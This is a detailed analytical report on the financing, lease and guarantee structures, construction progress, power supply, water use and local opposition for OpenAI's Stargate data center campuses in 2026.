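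There is also some reason to doubt the word "final". In February Oracle announced a plan to raise up to $50 billion during 2026 and said it expected to sell no more debt that year, according to GMT8 Press' *Oracle’s Up-to-$50 Billion 2026 Funding Plan Signals the Next Phase*. But it sold another $10 billion of notes in November. Oracle probably meant what it said both times, but its spending has tended to exceed its plans. In fiscal 2026 its capital spending was more than $5 billion above target.

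### OpenAI's fundraising and stock market listing

OpenAI has to make these payments with money from its customers or investors. Its last big funding round, in early 2026, raised $122 billion and valued the company at $852 billion, though investors did not provide all of the money at once. Rolfes puts the total equity OpenAI has raised at $181.2 billion.

If every investor pays what they promised, OpenAI's $122 billion funding round will more than cover the cash it expects to use in 2026 and 2027. The company used $3.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and projects about $27 billion for the full year and $63 billion for 2027. For 2028, PitchBook estimates that operations will consume about $85 billion, or $110 billion including capital spending and investments. That would bring the three-year total to between $175 billion and $200 billion, which is $53 billion to $78 billion more than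 the round provides. The gap would be smaller if OpenAI has cash left over from earlier rounds, and larger if sales are weaker than expected.

Oracle expects to stop burning cash in 2028. If OpenAI has to raise tens of billions of dollars that same year, Oracle's recovery will depend on whether investors still want to fund OpenAI.

OpenAI could raise the money by selling shares to the public. It filed confidentially for a stock market listing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, on 8 June 2026. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley are working on the offering. At the time, people familiar with the plans expected a listing as early as the autumn, but OpenAI said it had not decided on the timing and that "it may be a while".

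Later that month, OpenAI's advisers reportedly offered management a choice between listing in 2026 at less than $1 trillion and waiting until 2027 to try for $1 trillion. Sam Altman reportedly refused to lower the target, and the company was leaning toward waiting. Sarah Friar, the finance chief, had preferred 2027 since October 2025, partly because of the size of OpenAI's spending commitments. As of mid-July, the company had not committed to a date. It would have to make its filing public at least 15 days before it began pitching the shares to investors.

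Rolfes reads the delay as management admitting that public investors would not yet value OpenAI at $1 trillion. That may be right, though it rests on anonymous accounts of the talks. He also grants that waiting could be sensible, because by 2027 OpenAI might have more business customers and a real advertising business. OpenAI isn't obviously desperate for cash, and it planned to let employees sell shares at the $852 billion valuation, which removes one of the usual pressures to go public.

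A stock market listing would help OpenAI pay for the building but would not be enough on its own. If OpenAI were valued at $1 trillion and sold new shares worth 7% of that, it would raise $70 billion, only a little more than it expects to use up in 2027. It could also borrow. Lenders turned OpenAI down when it wanted to build its own data centers, but in June 2026 its rival Anthropic arranged $35 billion of debt to pay for chips, which suggests that lenders have become more willing to back AI companies. If OpenAI did borrow, it would owe interest on top of its purchase commitments, even if its revenue fell short.

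## The Ohio and Georgia campuses

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI announced two campuses with different arrangements from the one in Abilene, where it pays Oracle for the use of finished computers. In Pike County, Ohio, it is leasing entire buildings for 20 years, with a guarantee from its chip supplier. In Effingham County, Georgia, it is developing the site itself. The two would add roughly 11 GW to the 10 GW OpenAI claimed in April, though the Ohio figure is IT power and the Georgia figure is total power. Neither will supply any capacity before 2028, so they can't relieve the shortage OpenAI described in April.

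### The Ohio lease

SB Energy will build, own and operate the Ohio campus, called PORTS-Pike, on and around the site of a retired uranium enrichment plant. The lease covers 8,024 megawatts in phases from 2028 to 2032, according to *Route 23, Ohio* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter article that draws on SB Energy's prospectus.

OpenAI gets less for its rent there than it gets from Oracle. SB Energy provides everything up to the racks, and its customers bring their own servers and chips, according to a summary by Quartr, a financial data service, of SB Energy's November filing. In *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, a post that Jensen Huang published on the day of the deal, Nvidia estimates that each generation of its systems in the first 4.25 GW would bring it $150 billion to $200 billion.

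The rent is much smaller. SB Energy has a backlog of $430 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *SoftBank’s SB Energy AI infrastructure unit files to go public* (2026), nearly all of it presumably from OpenAI. Spread over 20 years and the 8.8 GW that SB Energy has under contract, that is about $2.4 billion per gigawatt a year. If OpenAI replaced the chips every five years, they would cost three to four times as much as the rent. Together, rent and chips would cost about $10 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt a year, before staff and possibly electricity, compared with the roughly $13 billion Oracle charges for everything. So OpenAI may not save much in Ohio, but it will control the computers and have to finance them.

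OpenAI has "secured" the 8 GW in the sense that it has signed a lease, but the lease is conditional. According to Cape Fear Advisors, OpenAI can terminate it if SB Energy misses certain milestones, and SB Energy can terminate it if OpenAI's credit support doesn't arrive on time.

SB Energy, the developer, started in 2019 as a renewable energy company and turned to AI infrastructure only in 2025, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing*. As of 19 November 2026, the company had no data center in operation. Satellite images from around the start of November showed cleared land near the first two buildings in Ohio but no foundations. The first 800 megawatts will mostly use existing power lines, but the rest of the campus needs new power plants, and SB Energy reports that its planned gas plants have no financing yet.

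### How Nvidia's guarantee works

A residual value guarantee is a promise that an asset will be worth at least a set amount. The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings* compares it to the structure behind a car lease. If the renter leaves, the owner sells the asset or finds another renter, and the guarantor pays only the shortfall.

In its quarterly report of 26 August 2026, Nvidia disclosed that it had entered into several such guarantees with affiliates of SB Energy, with a combined limit of $105 billion. They cover leases for about 4.25 GW, in nine phases. Nvidia also published the standard form of the contract, with many figures removed. It works roughly like this:

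1. When OpenAI's lease on a phase begins, Nvidia's guarantee for that phase takes effect. Nvidia expects the first in its fiscal year 2029, which starts in early 2028.
2. The guarantee is triggered if OpenAI's tenant company becomes insolvent or misses a payment and doesn't make it good in time. The tenant's parent company also guarantees the lease.
3. SB Energy draws first on the tenant's security deposit and on a reserve set aside for debt payments to cover what is due under the lease.
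4. Nvidia then chooses what to do. It can take over the lease, postpone the decision while making certain payments, or pay SB Energy for its loss.
5. If Nvidia pays the loss in full, along with any outstanding lease costs, it has no further obligation to SB Energy. It can try to recover the money from OpenAI, which has agreed to repay it.

If Nvidia had guaranteed a finished phase at $12 billion, OpenAI defaulted, and SB Energy could sell the phase for only $8 billion, Nvidia would owe about $4 billion. Nvidia redacted the actual formula, so outsiders can't calculate what a default would cost it. OpenAI's promise to repay Nvidia isn't worth much, because the guarantee is most likely to be used when OpenAI has run out of money.

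Nvidia's promise doesn't remove construction risk, so lenders financing an unfinished building still have to trust SB Energy to complete it. Nvidia owes nothing for a lost asset until the building meets the lease's readiness conditions, even if OpenAI has already defaulted. The form defines a separate payment for leases that end earlier, but Nvidia redacted how that payment works.

The guaranteed amount grows as SB Energy completes each phase, then falls over that phase's 20-year lease. The guarantee ends early if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating. At SB Energy's average rent, OpenAI would pay a little over $200 billion for the first 4.25 GW over 20 years, so the $105 billion limit is about half the total rent. The limit comes to about $25 billion per gigawatt, roughly twice the cost per gigawatt of the buildings at Abilene, partly because the guaranteed value also includes power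 and transmission costs.

In return, the campus will use only Nvidia's AI systems, with limited exceptions. Nvidia can also choose to support the remaining 3.75 GW or so. If it declines, OpenAI has to find another guarantor, SiliconANGLE reports. Nearly half of the Ohio capacity therefore still lacks the credit support that SB Energy requires.

### From $250 billion to $105 billion

Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5% during the day when reports appeared in July that the company might guarantee as much as $250 billion, according to Fortune's *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (2026). The deal Nvidia signed in August was less than half that size.

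The cut is probably weaker evidence about Nvidia's confidence than it seems. If the July figure was for the full 8 GW, covering only 4.25 GW would have reduced it to about $133 billion, which would account for around four-fifths of the cut. The rest would come from a lower guarantee per gigawatt, down from about $31 billion to $25 billion. If Nvidia later backed the second half on the same terms, its total exposure would rise to nearly $200 billion.

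The Next Web argues that the form of Nvidia's guarantee matters more than its size, since it now covers the value of the buildings and not what OpenAI owes. The change improves Nvidia's position, because SB Energy has to account for what the campus is still worth before Nvidia pays for a loss. But "not backing OpenAI's rent" is too strong, because Nvidia describes its support as covering defined portions of lease and power payments, as well as residual value. A fall in the market value of data centers wouldn't trigger the guarantee as long as OpenAI kept paying.

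The State of AI pointed out that Huang's post explained the deal at length but didn't mention the $105 billion. Nvidia disclosed that number the same day in a securities filing, under the item for new debts and off-balance-sheet obligations.

Nvidia could afford to pay even the maximum of $105 billion. Its operating income was about $64 billion in the quarter to July 2026, and at that rate it would earn $105 billion in about five months. But the commitment is far larger than Nvidia's similar guarantees for other AI cloud companies, which have a combined maximum of $3.5 billion.

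### Nvidia's stake in SB Energy

Nvidia is also becoming a shareholder in SB Energy, the landlord. It has paid $1.5 billion in advance for shares at a 10% discount to the price in SB Energy's initial public offering (IPO). It agreed to buy another $1.5 billion at the full IPO price, but that agreement ends if the purchase hasn't closed by 15 May 2027. *全球最大数据中心融资遇阻！*, a Chinese report by 卜 that cites the New York Times, says Nvidia had cut its investment from $3 billion to $1.5 billion. This appears to be a misunderstanding, since the prospectus includes both purchases.

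SB Energy filed for an IPO on 1 September 2026 and reportedly hoped to raise $5 billion to $7 billion at a valuation above $50 billion. Its banks couldn't find enough buyers at that price. SB Energy arranged a call at which OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, and its infrastructure head, Sachin Katti, spoke to investors about the Ohio project, but still had to postpone the sale. In October it was considering holding it in December or 2027, according to The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO*.

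Even a successful IPO would pay for only a small part of the campus. At Abilene's cost per gigawatt, 8 GW of buildings would cost about $100 billion, not including power plants. SB Energy has to borrow most of that, which is why it needs Nvidia's guarantee more than Nvidia's $3 billion. But lenders also expect SB Energy to put in equity, and the delay makes the equity harder to raise.

### The Georgia campus

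OpenAI calls the Georgia site Project Camellia. The company plans four buildings on 1,400 acres in an industrial park about 45 minutes from Savannah, according to w.media's *OpenAI plans to build its own 3.2 GW data center campus* (2026). The utility Georgia Power will deliver 3.2 GW in phases between 2028 and 2032.

Effingham County's leaders put the cost of the campus at $20 billion, while Baxtel's *OpenAI Secures Approval For 3.2GW Power Deal For Georgia Data Center* puts it at more than $30 billion. Neither figure can include the computers, because at the industry's rule of thumb of $50 billion per gigawatt, the finished campus would cost about $160 billion. At Abilene's prices, the buildings alone would cost about $40 billion.

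OpenAI hasn't settled how the site will be financed or who will run it. In its announcement, OpenAI listed both among the matters that need "significant work", so it might run all of the campus, part of it or none. It also called the project "entirely privately funded" there and didn't mention any tax incentives. OpenAI expects to become the county's largest taxpayer and to pay hundreds of millions of dollars in state and local taxes.

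OpenAI's main promise to residents is that the project won't raise their electricity bills. OpenAI will pay the full cost of the infrastructure and service it needs, and it says that state rules prevent Georgia Power from passing those costs on to existing customers. The project will also use less power when demand is high. Baxtel reports that the project can cut its use by up to 1 GW, almost a third of the total, which could help the grid on the hottest afternoons. OpenAI hasn't explained how that would affect the work running at the time.

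OpenAI's other promises are smaller. It expects the campus, which will use a closed cooling loop like Abilene's, to need about as much water as an office building with the same number of employees. It has promised to spend $80 million on local priorities over the life of the project, or 0.4% of the county's lower estimate of the project's cost. It is also offering Georgia students up to $71 million in credits for Codex, its coding tool, although these cost OpenAI less than their face value. An independent firm will publish a yearly audit of whether OpenAI has kept its commitments.

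OpenAI has practical reasons to be generous. A week before the announcement, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed an order meant to stop large technology companies from building new data centers in the state for a year. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that companies would get approval only if they treated local communities well, and that those communities had become "a lot more sophisticated", according to Axios' *OpenAI plans 3.2-gigawatt data center in Georgia* (2026).

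OpenAI and SB Energy each first offered Pike County, Ohio, $40 million. In November, Pike County (2026) published proposed terms that would exempt the campus buildings from property tax for 15 years in exchange for $1.5 billion in fixed payments, assuming SB Energy builds all 17. The county also wants $300 million as construction loans close on the first, third and fifth buildings, provided SB Energy gets a sales tax exemption on construction materials. SB Energy hadn't agreed to these terms when the county published them for comment.

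### Is OpenAI going back to owning data centers?

In April 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sidelined data centers of its own. ConstructConnect's *Project Spotlight* calls the Georgia campus the first known U.S. case of OpenAI moving, at scale, from mostly leasing computing capacity to taking a more direct role in building it.

| | Abilene, Texas | Pike County, Ohio | Effingham County, Georgia |
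|---|---|---|---|
| Owns the buildings | Crusoe and its partners | SB Energy | Not announced |
| Provides the computers | Oracle | OpenAI | Not announced |
| Reassures the lenders | Oracle | Nvidia, for the first 4.25 GW | Not announced |
| First power | Already running | 2028 | 2028 |

The Ohio deal reverses OpenAI's decision to rely on cloud providers, but not its retreat from ownership. OpenAI will choose and run its own computers, in exchange for a much longer commitment than its five-year contract with Oracle. It will own none of the buildings, even after 20 years of rent. Unlike most of its purchase commitments, the lease will appear on its balance sheet as each phase opens. OpenAI also owns a small part of SB Energy, but this gives it little say over the campus.

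OpenAI gave up on owning data centers because lenders wouldn't finance them on acceptable terms. Georgia could reverse that, depending on who borrows the money. OpenAI hasn't named anyone who will guarantee its loans there. It could raise the money itself, perhaps after going public, or it could prepare the site, arrange the power and then sell the project to a developer that leases it back. In the second case, OpenAI would have taken on the design and the early risk but would again be a tenant.

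On the day OpenAI announced the Georgia project, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had raised its forecast for spending on computing power through 2030 from about $600 billion to about $750 billion, according to ConstructConnect.

### The argument over circular financing

Critics worry that Nvidia is helping create the demand for its own chips. Its credit makes the Ohio campus possible, OpenAI fills the campus with Nvidia's systems, and Nvidia reports the sales as evidence of strong demand. Nvidia is also a major investor in OpenAI, so if OpenAI failed, Nvidia could lose a large customer and much of its investment just as SB Energy called on the guarantee. Axios expected the deal to revive fears of a "circular" AI bubble that could put the wider financial system at risk (*OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee*, 2026).

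SB Energy also has circular deals with OpenAI. In January 2026 it agreed to become a major OpenAI customer as part of the deal in which OpenAI and SoftBank invested $1 billion in SB Energy, according to OpenAI (2026). It also gave OpenAI warrants, or rights to acquire its shares, for becoming the main tenant of its campus in Milam County, Texas. w.media's *SoftBank’s AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq* reports that those warrants were worth $5.5 billion by the end of June. SB Energy treats the warrants as a discount on OpenAI's rent, though their value depends on OpenAI itself.

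Nvidia responded to the charge of circular financing by saying, "No. OpenAI will pay the lease." It argued that it was securing land and power for its systems just as it secures memory and other scarce components. The site should last for several generations of chips, and Nvidia believes another AI company or cloud provider could use the capacity if OpenAI left. Nvidia also said most of its customers would continue to arrange their own sites, but that AI labs needed help because they were growing "faster than their balance sheets and long-term credit profiles can support".

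Nvidia is right that the guarantee gives OpenAI no money to spend on chips. Nvidia pays only if OpenAI defaults, so the guarantee is less circular than Nvidia's direct investments in OpenAI. The critics' stronger point is that OpenAI couldn't have leased the campus on its own credit. The contract supports them, since under the guarantee's standard form SB Energy agreed to the lease "if and only if" Nvidia signed. OpenAI's demand may be genuine, but OpenAI can act on it in Ohio only because Nvidia has taken on some of the risk.

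Buildings and power connections outlast chips, and in 2026 developers quickly found new tenants for sites that OpenAI had turned down, which supports the argument about long-lived sites. But OpenAI is most likely to default when the whole industry is short of money. Nvidia would then have to find tenants for up to 4.25 GW in a weak market, probably while its own sales were falling.

Fortune calls the project a test of whether AI can earn enough from outside the industry to justify the spending within it. That is the right test, because OpenAI's rent payments are circular if the money comes from Nvidia or SoftBank rather than from customers' subscriptions, regardless of who guarantees the rent. OpenAI plans to use both revenue and investors' money in Ohio.

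## Building and powering the sites

When OpenAI said in April 2026 that it had secured 10 gigawatts, only two buildings were running on Stargate's American campuses, both at Abilene, with a combined IT power of about 200 megawatts. By 10 September Oracle had delivered six buildings there, with 618 megawatts, and the last two were probably running by early November. The other campuses were still under construction. OpenAI also rents capacity elsewhere, but the campuses account for most of the 10 gigawatts.

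### Epoch AI's survey

Most of what the public knows about progress at the sites comes from Epoch AI. It finds data centers through company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media, then uses satellite images, permits, company statements and models to estimate each site's power, computing capacity and cost, according to its *Methodology*. Chillers and cooling towers are the most useful features in the images because their size shows how much heat a data center can remove, and therefore roughly how much power it can use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

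In its survey of 17 April 2026, Epoch AI put operating capacity at 0.6 GW, all of it at Abilene. The seven American sites had more than 9 GW planned, comparable to New York City's peak demand.

Epoch AI's figure for Abilene was about twice what it should have been because it counted four buildings as running. On 22 April, Oracle posted that 200 megawatts was operational there, which is the IT power of two buildings, and Epoch AI cut its estimate to 0.3 GW the next day. So about 3% of the planned capacity was running when OpenAI made its claim on 29 April. The correction also removes most of the disagreement with Cleanview, whose figure of about 0.2 GW is close to the IT power of two buildings.

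Satellite images show construction much better than they show whether computers are working. In a picture from 24 March, Abilene's third and fourth buildings looked complete. The only visible hint that they weren't fully running was that fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the first two.

The table below adds later news to the survey. The delivery dates for the Oracle sites are the ones Oracle gave in June 2026.

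| Site | Planned facility power | Main power source | Latest known progress | First computers due | Epoch AI's date for full operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Grid and on-site gas | Six of eight buildings delivered by 10 September 2026 | Running since September 2025 | November 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | On-site gas | First racks promised "within weeks" on 20 November 2026 | First half of 2027 | November 2028 |
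| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | On-site fuel cells that use gas | Under construction in September 2026, with no gas pipeline | First half of 2027 | Last quarter of 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Mostly on-site, type unknown | Nothing running on 19 November 2026 | First building due by October 2026 | End of 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Grid | Foundation work in February 2026 | Second half of 2027 | Last quarter of 2028 |
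| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Grid, with batteries | Foundation work in March 2026 | Second half of 2027 | Last quarter of 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Grid | Some land cleared by February 2026 | 2026, as OpenAI planned in September 2025 | None given |

### From contract to running computers

A data center goes through roughly six steps, and the Stargate sites give some idea of how long each one takes.

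| Step | What it involves | Time taken so far |
|---|---|---|
| Land and permits | Clearing the ground and getting approval for construction, water and emissions | Work began within about six months of the contract at the four newer Oracle sites, but New Mexico had not decided on an air permit a year after the contract |
| Power | A substation and power lines, or an on-site plant with a fuel supply | Abilene's main substation was unfinished in September 2025 and looked complete in July 2026 |
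| Building | Foundations, steel frame and roof | Over eight months from land clearing to roofing at Shackelford County's first building, and a planned 18 months to completion |
| Cooling | Chillers, pipes and electrical equipment | About six months at Abilene's fourth building, from a finished roof to looking complete |
| Chips | Delivering and connecting the racks | About three months for 50,000 GPUs in Abilene's first building |
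| Testing | Running everything under load before handover | Included in the three months at Abilene, while Epoch AI allows six months for installation and testing at Shackelford County |

The steps in building a site overlap, so adding up their durations would overstate the total time. Abilene's first building went from land clearing to full operation in about 16 months, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. A whole campus usually takes longer. Among the sites Epoch AI tracks, the time from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power ranges from 1 to 3.6 years, including projections for unfinished sites, and *OpenAI Stargate Milam* puts the median at 2 to 2.5 years.

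Builders sometimes start work before OpenAI signs a lease. In Milam County, crews began clearing land in September 2025, more than three months before OpenAI and SoftBank announced the lease.

Installing chips is probably not what limits the pace. Between the end of May and 10 September 2026, Oracle delivered 850 megawatts to its AI customers, nearly three times as much as in the whole previous quarter, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. At that rate, it could fill the four newer Oracle campuses, which should have roughly 4.8 GW of IT power, in about a year and a half if the buildings were ready and Nvidia could supply the chips. Oracle had already reported cutting the time from receiving a rack to earning revenue from it by 60% in several months. The equipment is expensive and earns nothing while it waits, so Oracle has good reason to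 install it quickly and buys it very late in the process, as AllMind AI's *ORCL Q2 2026 Earnings Call* reports.

Construction takes the longest, but it is fairly predictable. Power is less predictable, and a finished building can't open without it. Abilene's site already had a 200-megawatt substation, built in 2022 and expanded in 2024, which was enough for the first two buildings. Without it, those buildings might have had to wait for the larger substation, which was still unfinished when the first building opened. Developers starting on empty land have no existing substation to use, so power is the step most likely to delay Stargate's other large sites.

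### Abilene's eight buildings

In its September 2025 fact sheet, Oracle expected all eight Abilene buildings to be complete in mid-2026. The builders nearly met that schedule. A satellite image from late July 2026 shows the last four buildings with their structures and roofs complete, although crews were still fitting them out.

The computers took longer. According to Converge Digest, Oracle said in June that it had delivered 42% of the campus's capacity and expected to deliver another 35% within 90 days and the rest in the following quarter. By 10 September it had delivered 75%, close to the 77% it had expected.

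The number of chips supports Oracle's account. Each building holds 50,000 GPUs, so the first two had 100,000. Oracle said it installed 131,000 more between June and August, 1.9 times as many as in the previous three months, which implies about 69,000 in the spring. The total would then be 169,000 by the end of May, or 42% of the 400,000 planned, and 300,000 by the end of August, enough to fill six buildings. On these figures, the third building was full by June and the fourth was more than a third full. Cleanview reported that neither was online that month, perhaps because it takes time to put delivered chips into service.

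Nobody has confirmed the last two buildings in the same way, and Oracle gave no date for them on its September call. Epoch AI estimates that they were running by 1 November. It bases this on the eighth building, which in March 2026 looked roughly as the third had in September 2025, about seven months before Epoch expected the third to open. If the estimate is right, Abilene reached full capacity about four months after Oracle's mid-2026 date, a modest delay for a project of this size. Epoch AI was also too optimistic in 2025, when it expected the campus to pass 1 GW of facility power in July 2026, which requires at least seven buildings.

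OpenAI began using the campus before all of it was finished. Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, said in September that OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra there.

The finished campus needs 1.2 GW of facility power to supply 824 MW to its IT equipment, or 103 MW per building. Epoch AI puts the campus's total cost at $31.2 billion, including the chips.

### Shackelford County

Vantage promised its first Shackelford County building for the second half of 2026. But state filings list a construction completion date of 15 February 2027, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*. Epoch AI adds six months for installation and testing and expects the building to be fully operational in August 2027.

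Oracle's dates are earlier. In June it said deliveries to the customer would begin in the first half of 2027, and on 20 November it said the first Vera Rubin racks would be handed over within weeks. Racks can go into a building before it is finished. At Abilene, the first racks arrived in June 2025, although some interior work wasn't due to finish until September. The building was fully running about three months after they arrived. If racks reach Shackelford County in December and installation takes as long, the first building could be running in March 2027.

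Epoch AI's six-month allowance also looks long compared with the delays at Abilene. Epoch AI says the second building there opened on the completion date that filings gave for its data halls, and the fourth opened roughly two or three months after its filed date. The filings for the two campuses may cover different amounts of interior work, and Vera Rubin, a new system, could take longer to install. Still, Oracle's forecast of the first half of 2027 seems reasonable.

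The site had 115 megawatts of power available by June 2026, more than a month early. Each building will probably need about 200 megawatts at full load, so Vantage and its power supplier have to add more before the first one can run at full load.

Even if Oracle is right, OpenAI will probably get little or no new capacity from its Stargate campuses for a few months after Abilene is finished. On Epoch AI's more cautious schedule, the gap would last until August. Under that schedule, Shackelford County would have three buildings and 420 megawatts of IT power running by the end of 2027, seven buildings by mid-May 2028 and all ten that November, so most of OpenAI's payments for that campus would start in 2028 or later.

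### The SoftBank sites and the northern campuses

OpenAI made its most ambitious promises about the two SoftBank sites. In September 2025 it said that Lordstown was on track to open in 2026 and that Lordstown and Milam County could together reach 1.5 GW within 18 months, or by March 2027.

The Lordstown site will almost certainly miss its date. Images from February 2026 showed some cleared land but no large data center under construction. If SoftBank had started the next day and built as fast as Crusoe did at Abilene, the first building would have opened in June 2027. The site is mainly a factory where SoftBank and Foxconn, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, are to make AI servers and data center equipment. Baxtel describes the campus as "initially designed" to host a data center for Stargate, which may mean the plan has changed. Lordstown has also banned future data centers.

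That leaves Milam County to supply nearly all of the 1.5 GW. In March 2026 steel framing and roofing were under way on its first building, which filings said SB Energy would deliver by October. But SB Energy still had no data center in operation on 19 November. Epoch AI expects the full 1.2 GW at the end of 2028, 21 months after OpenAI's date, partly because construction delays are more common than early finishes. Even a campus that took the usual time would be ready around January 2028, ten months late. OpenAI said only that the sites "could" scale that quickly, which isn't a firm commitment, but its estimate was very optimistic.

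The Michigan and Wisconsin campuses have looser schedules, which leave some room for delays. Related Digital started work in Saline Township, Michigan, in the last quarter of 2025, and foundations for the first building were visible by 12 March 2026. Oracle said in June that the core of the campus's network was ahead of schedule and would arrive by the end of the year. Vantage broke ground in Port Washington, Wisconsin, in the first quarter of 2026. At Abilene's pace, the first Michigan building would be running in early 2027 and the first Wisconsin one around the middle of that year. Oracle has promised both for the second half of 2027.

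### On-site gas or the grid

A developer who wants a gigawatt from the grid usually has to wait while the utility studies the request and builds new lines, substations and sometimes power plants. Generating electricity on site, usually from natural gas, can avoid much of that wait. Epoch AI thinks this will probably save the Stargate sites time but cost more. One reason for the higher cost is that a campus without a grid connection needs spare generators in case some fail.

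Plans for the Shackelford County, Doña Ana County and Milam County sites call for generating all or most of their power on site. These three sites account for 5.4 GW, well over half of the seven sites' planned capacity. The Shackelford County site will use large piston engines, which a developer can add a few at a time as buildings open. The Abilene site uses both on-site gas and the grid. Oracle planned to draw mainly on the grid there and eventually keep the gas turbines for backup instead of diesel generators.

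In Michigan, the utility DTE Energy will supply all the power, and the project will pay for batteries to support it. The Port Washington campus will also use the grid and will get 70% of its power from solar, wind and battery storage, according to Epoch AI.

For the neighbors, on-site power should have less effect on electricity bills than grid power, because it avoids putting a huge new load on the local grid. But it brings engines, turbines or fuel cells to the site, along with a gas pipeline and emissions that need a permit.

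Companies have little experience generating this much power for a single customer. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers, counted 22 manufacturers with large orders for off-grid data center power, up from 12 a year earlier. It warned that much of this work has "never been done at this scale or speed". Its examples of troubled projects included the Doña Ana County campus, known as Project Jupiter.

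### The missing pipeline in New Mexico

Project Jupiter is the largest of the seven sites and has the least certain power supply. Its developers first planned to use gas turbines. In January 2026 Transwestern, part of the pipeline company Energy Transfer, asked federal regulators for fast approval of a 17-mile, $60 million pipeline to the site, according to Cleanview. Federal staff objected in April that the application was incomplete.

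New Mexico's land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, has twice refused to let the pipeline cross state land, in March and on 15 July. She objected to the project's emissions and water use, and said it would bring "no significant benefits for state lands". Just before the original opening date of 15 August, Transwestern postponed the pipeline's opening to 1 February 2027, as reported in The Next Web's *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (2026).

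The campus can't easily do without this pipeline, which would carry up to 400 million cubic feet of gas a day. If the generators turned about half of the gas's energy into electricity, they would produce roughly 2.4 GW, about what the campus needs.

On 27 April, two days before OpenAI's claim, Oracle and the developer BorderPlex replaced the turbines and diesel generators with up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells from Bloom Energy. A fuel cell makes electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it. It gives off much less local air pollution than a turbine but still releases carbon dioxide. Oracle's *We’ve overhauled Project Jupiter’s power plan* (2026) presents the change as a response to the community and a clearer way to comply with the state's clean energy law. SemiAnalysis called it an "emergency" change caused by permitting delays. Both explanations are plausible, since a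 cleaner plant should be easier to permit and for residents to accept.

Fuel cells can also be quick to install. Bloom has promised power in as little as 55 days in some cases, according to Nevokshonoff in *Cracks in the Pipe*, but fast installation doesn't help much while there is no gas to run the cells.

The project also needs an air quality permit. In August the New Mexico Supreme Court paused the permit hearing, due to start on 14 September, after the environmental group New Energy Economy argued that holding it was premature while the pipeline lacked approval. Yucca Growth Infrastructure, one of the developers, warned that the delay could make it impossible to meet the state's 23 November deadline for a decision (KANW, *New Mexico’s top court denies Project Jupiter request*, 2026). New Energy Economy replied that the developers had chosen to build before they had the approvals. On 17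 September the court unanimously lifted the pause and rejected an environmental group's challenge (Salas, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*, 2026). That left the state environment department about two months to hold the hearing and decide.

Forecasts for the site differ by about two years. Oracle said in June that it would start delivering computers in the first half of 2027. *New Mexico Rejects Gas Pipeline for Oracle's 2.5GW Project Jupiter Data Center* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports that Oracle still considered the project on schedule after the second refusal in July. SemiAnalysis moved its main forecast for first power from 2027 to 2029, according to Hunterbrook's *Bloom's Big Lie*, a report highly critical of Bloom. Epoch AI's directory, updated on 17 September, still projects full capacity in the last quarter of 2028.

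Oracle can meet its date only if the pipeline opens close to 1 February, and Transwestern still needs either state permission or another route. The 2029 estimate may be too pessimistic, because construction is continuing and the fuel cells could start soon after the gas arrives. But a delay of several months beyond Oracle's date seems more likely than not. The site accounts for nearly a quarter of the seven campuses' planned capacity, so a long delay there would leave OpenAI well short of having 10 GW running by 2029, even though the company can count the site as secured today.

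### How much water the sites use

At least six of the seven Stargate sites will cool their chips with closed water loops instead of evaporating water. The water absorbs heat from the chips, chillers transfer that heat to the outside air, and the same water circulates again.

This takes extra electricity, which probably helps explain why Abilene's facility power is nearly 1.5 times its IT power. Epoch AI says the typical ratio is about 1.3.

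OpenAI estimates that cooling the Abilene campus takes as much water a year as four households use. Oracle expects it to take less, at 12,625 gallons a year per building, or about 101,000 gallons for the whole campus, which is roughly what one household uses.

Filling the cooling system takes far more water than running it for a year. OpenAI's figure of two Olympic swimming pools per building comes to about 10.5 million gallons for all eight buildings. The system would take about 26 years to use that much by OpenAI's estimate, or a century by Oracle's. It needs to be filled only once, unless the operators have to drain and refill it.

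These figures leave out the water used during construction, which has been a bigger issue in New Mexico. An emergency well supplied millions of gallons to the Project Jupiter site, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *New Mexico Supreme Court Pauses Illegal Water Use for Project Jupiter Construction* (2026). The group sued, arguing that the state had illegally approved the well without a public hearing. In August the state's Supreme Court temporarily suspended the approval. Residents can have reason to worry about the water used in construction even if Oracle is right that the finished campus will need little.

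### Local opposition

Data centers have become unpopular in the United States. In a March 2026 Gallup survey, 71% of adults opposed building AI data centers in their area. By the summer, the Pew Research Center found that 54% considered data centers mostly bad for the environment, up from 39% in January. Both results appear in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*. The Next Web reports that 500 American towns have blocked data centers. Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion* reports that Texas also had a moratorium on new approvals by August. The moratorium is more likely to affect future projects than the three Texas campuses already under construction.

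Residents have campaigned against Stargate's Michigan campus, but construction has gone ahead. Lordstown's ban applies to future data centers. In New Mexico, the main obstacles have come from a state official and the courts. It is the only place so far where opposition has clearly threatened to delay a large Stargate campus, partly because the project needs permission for a pipeline as well as for the buildings.

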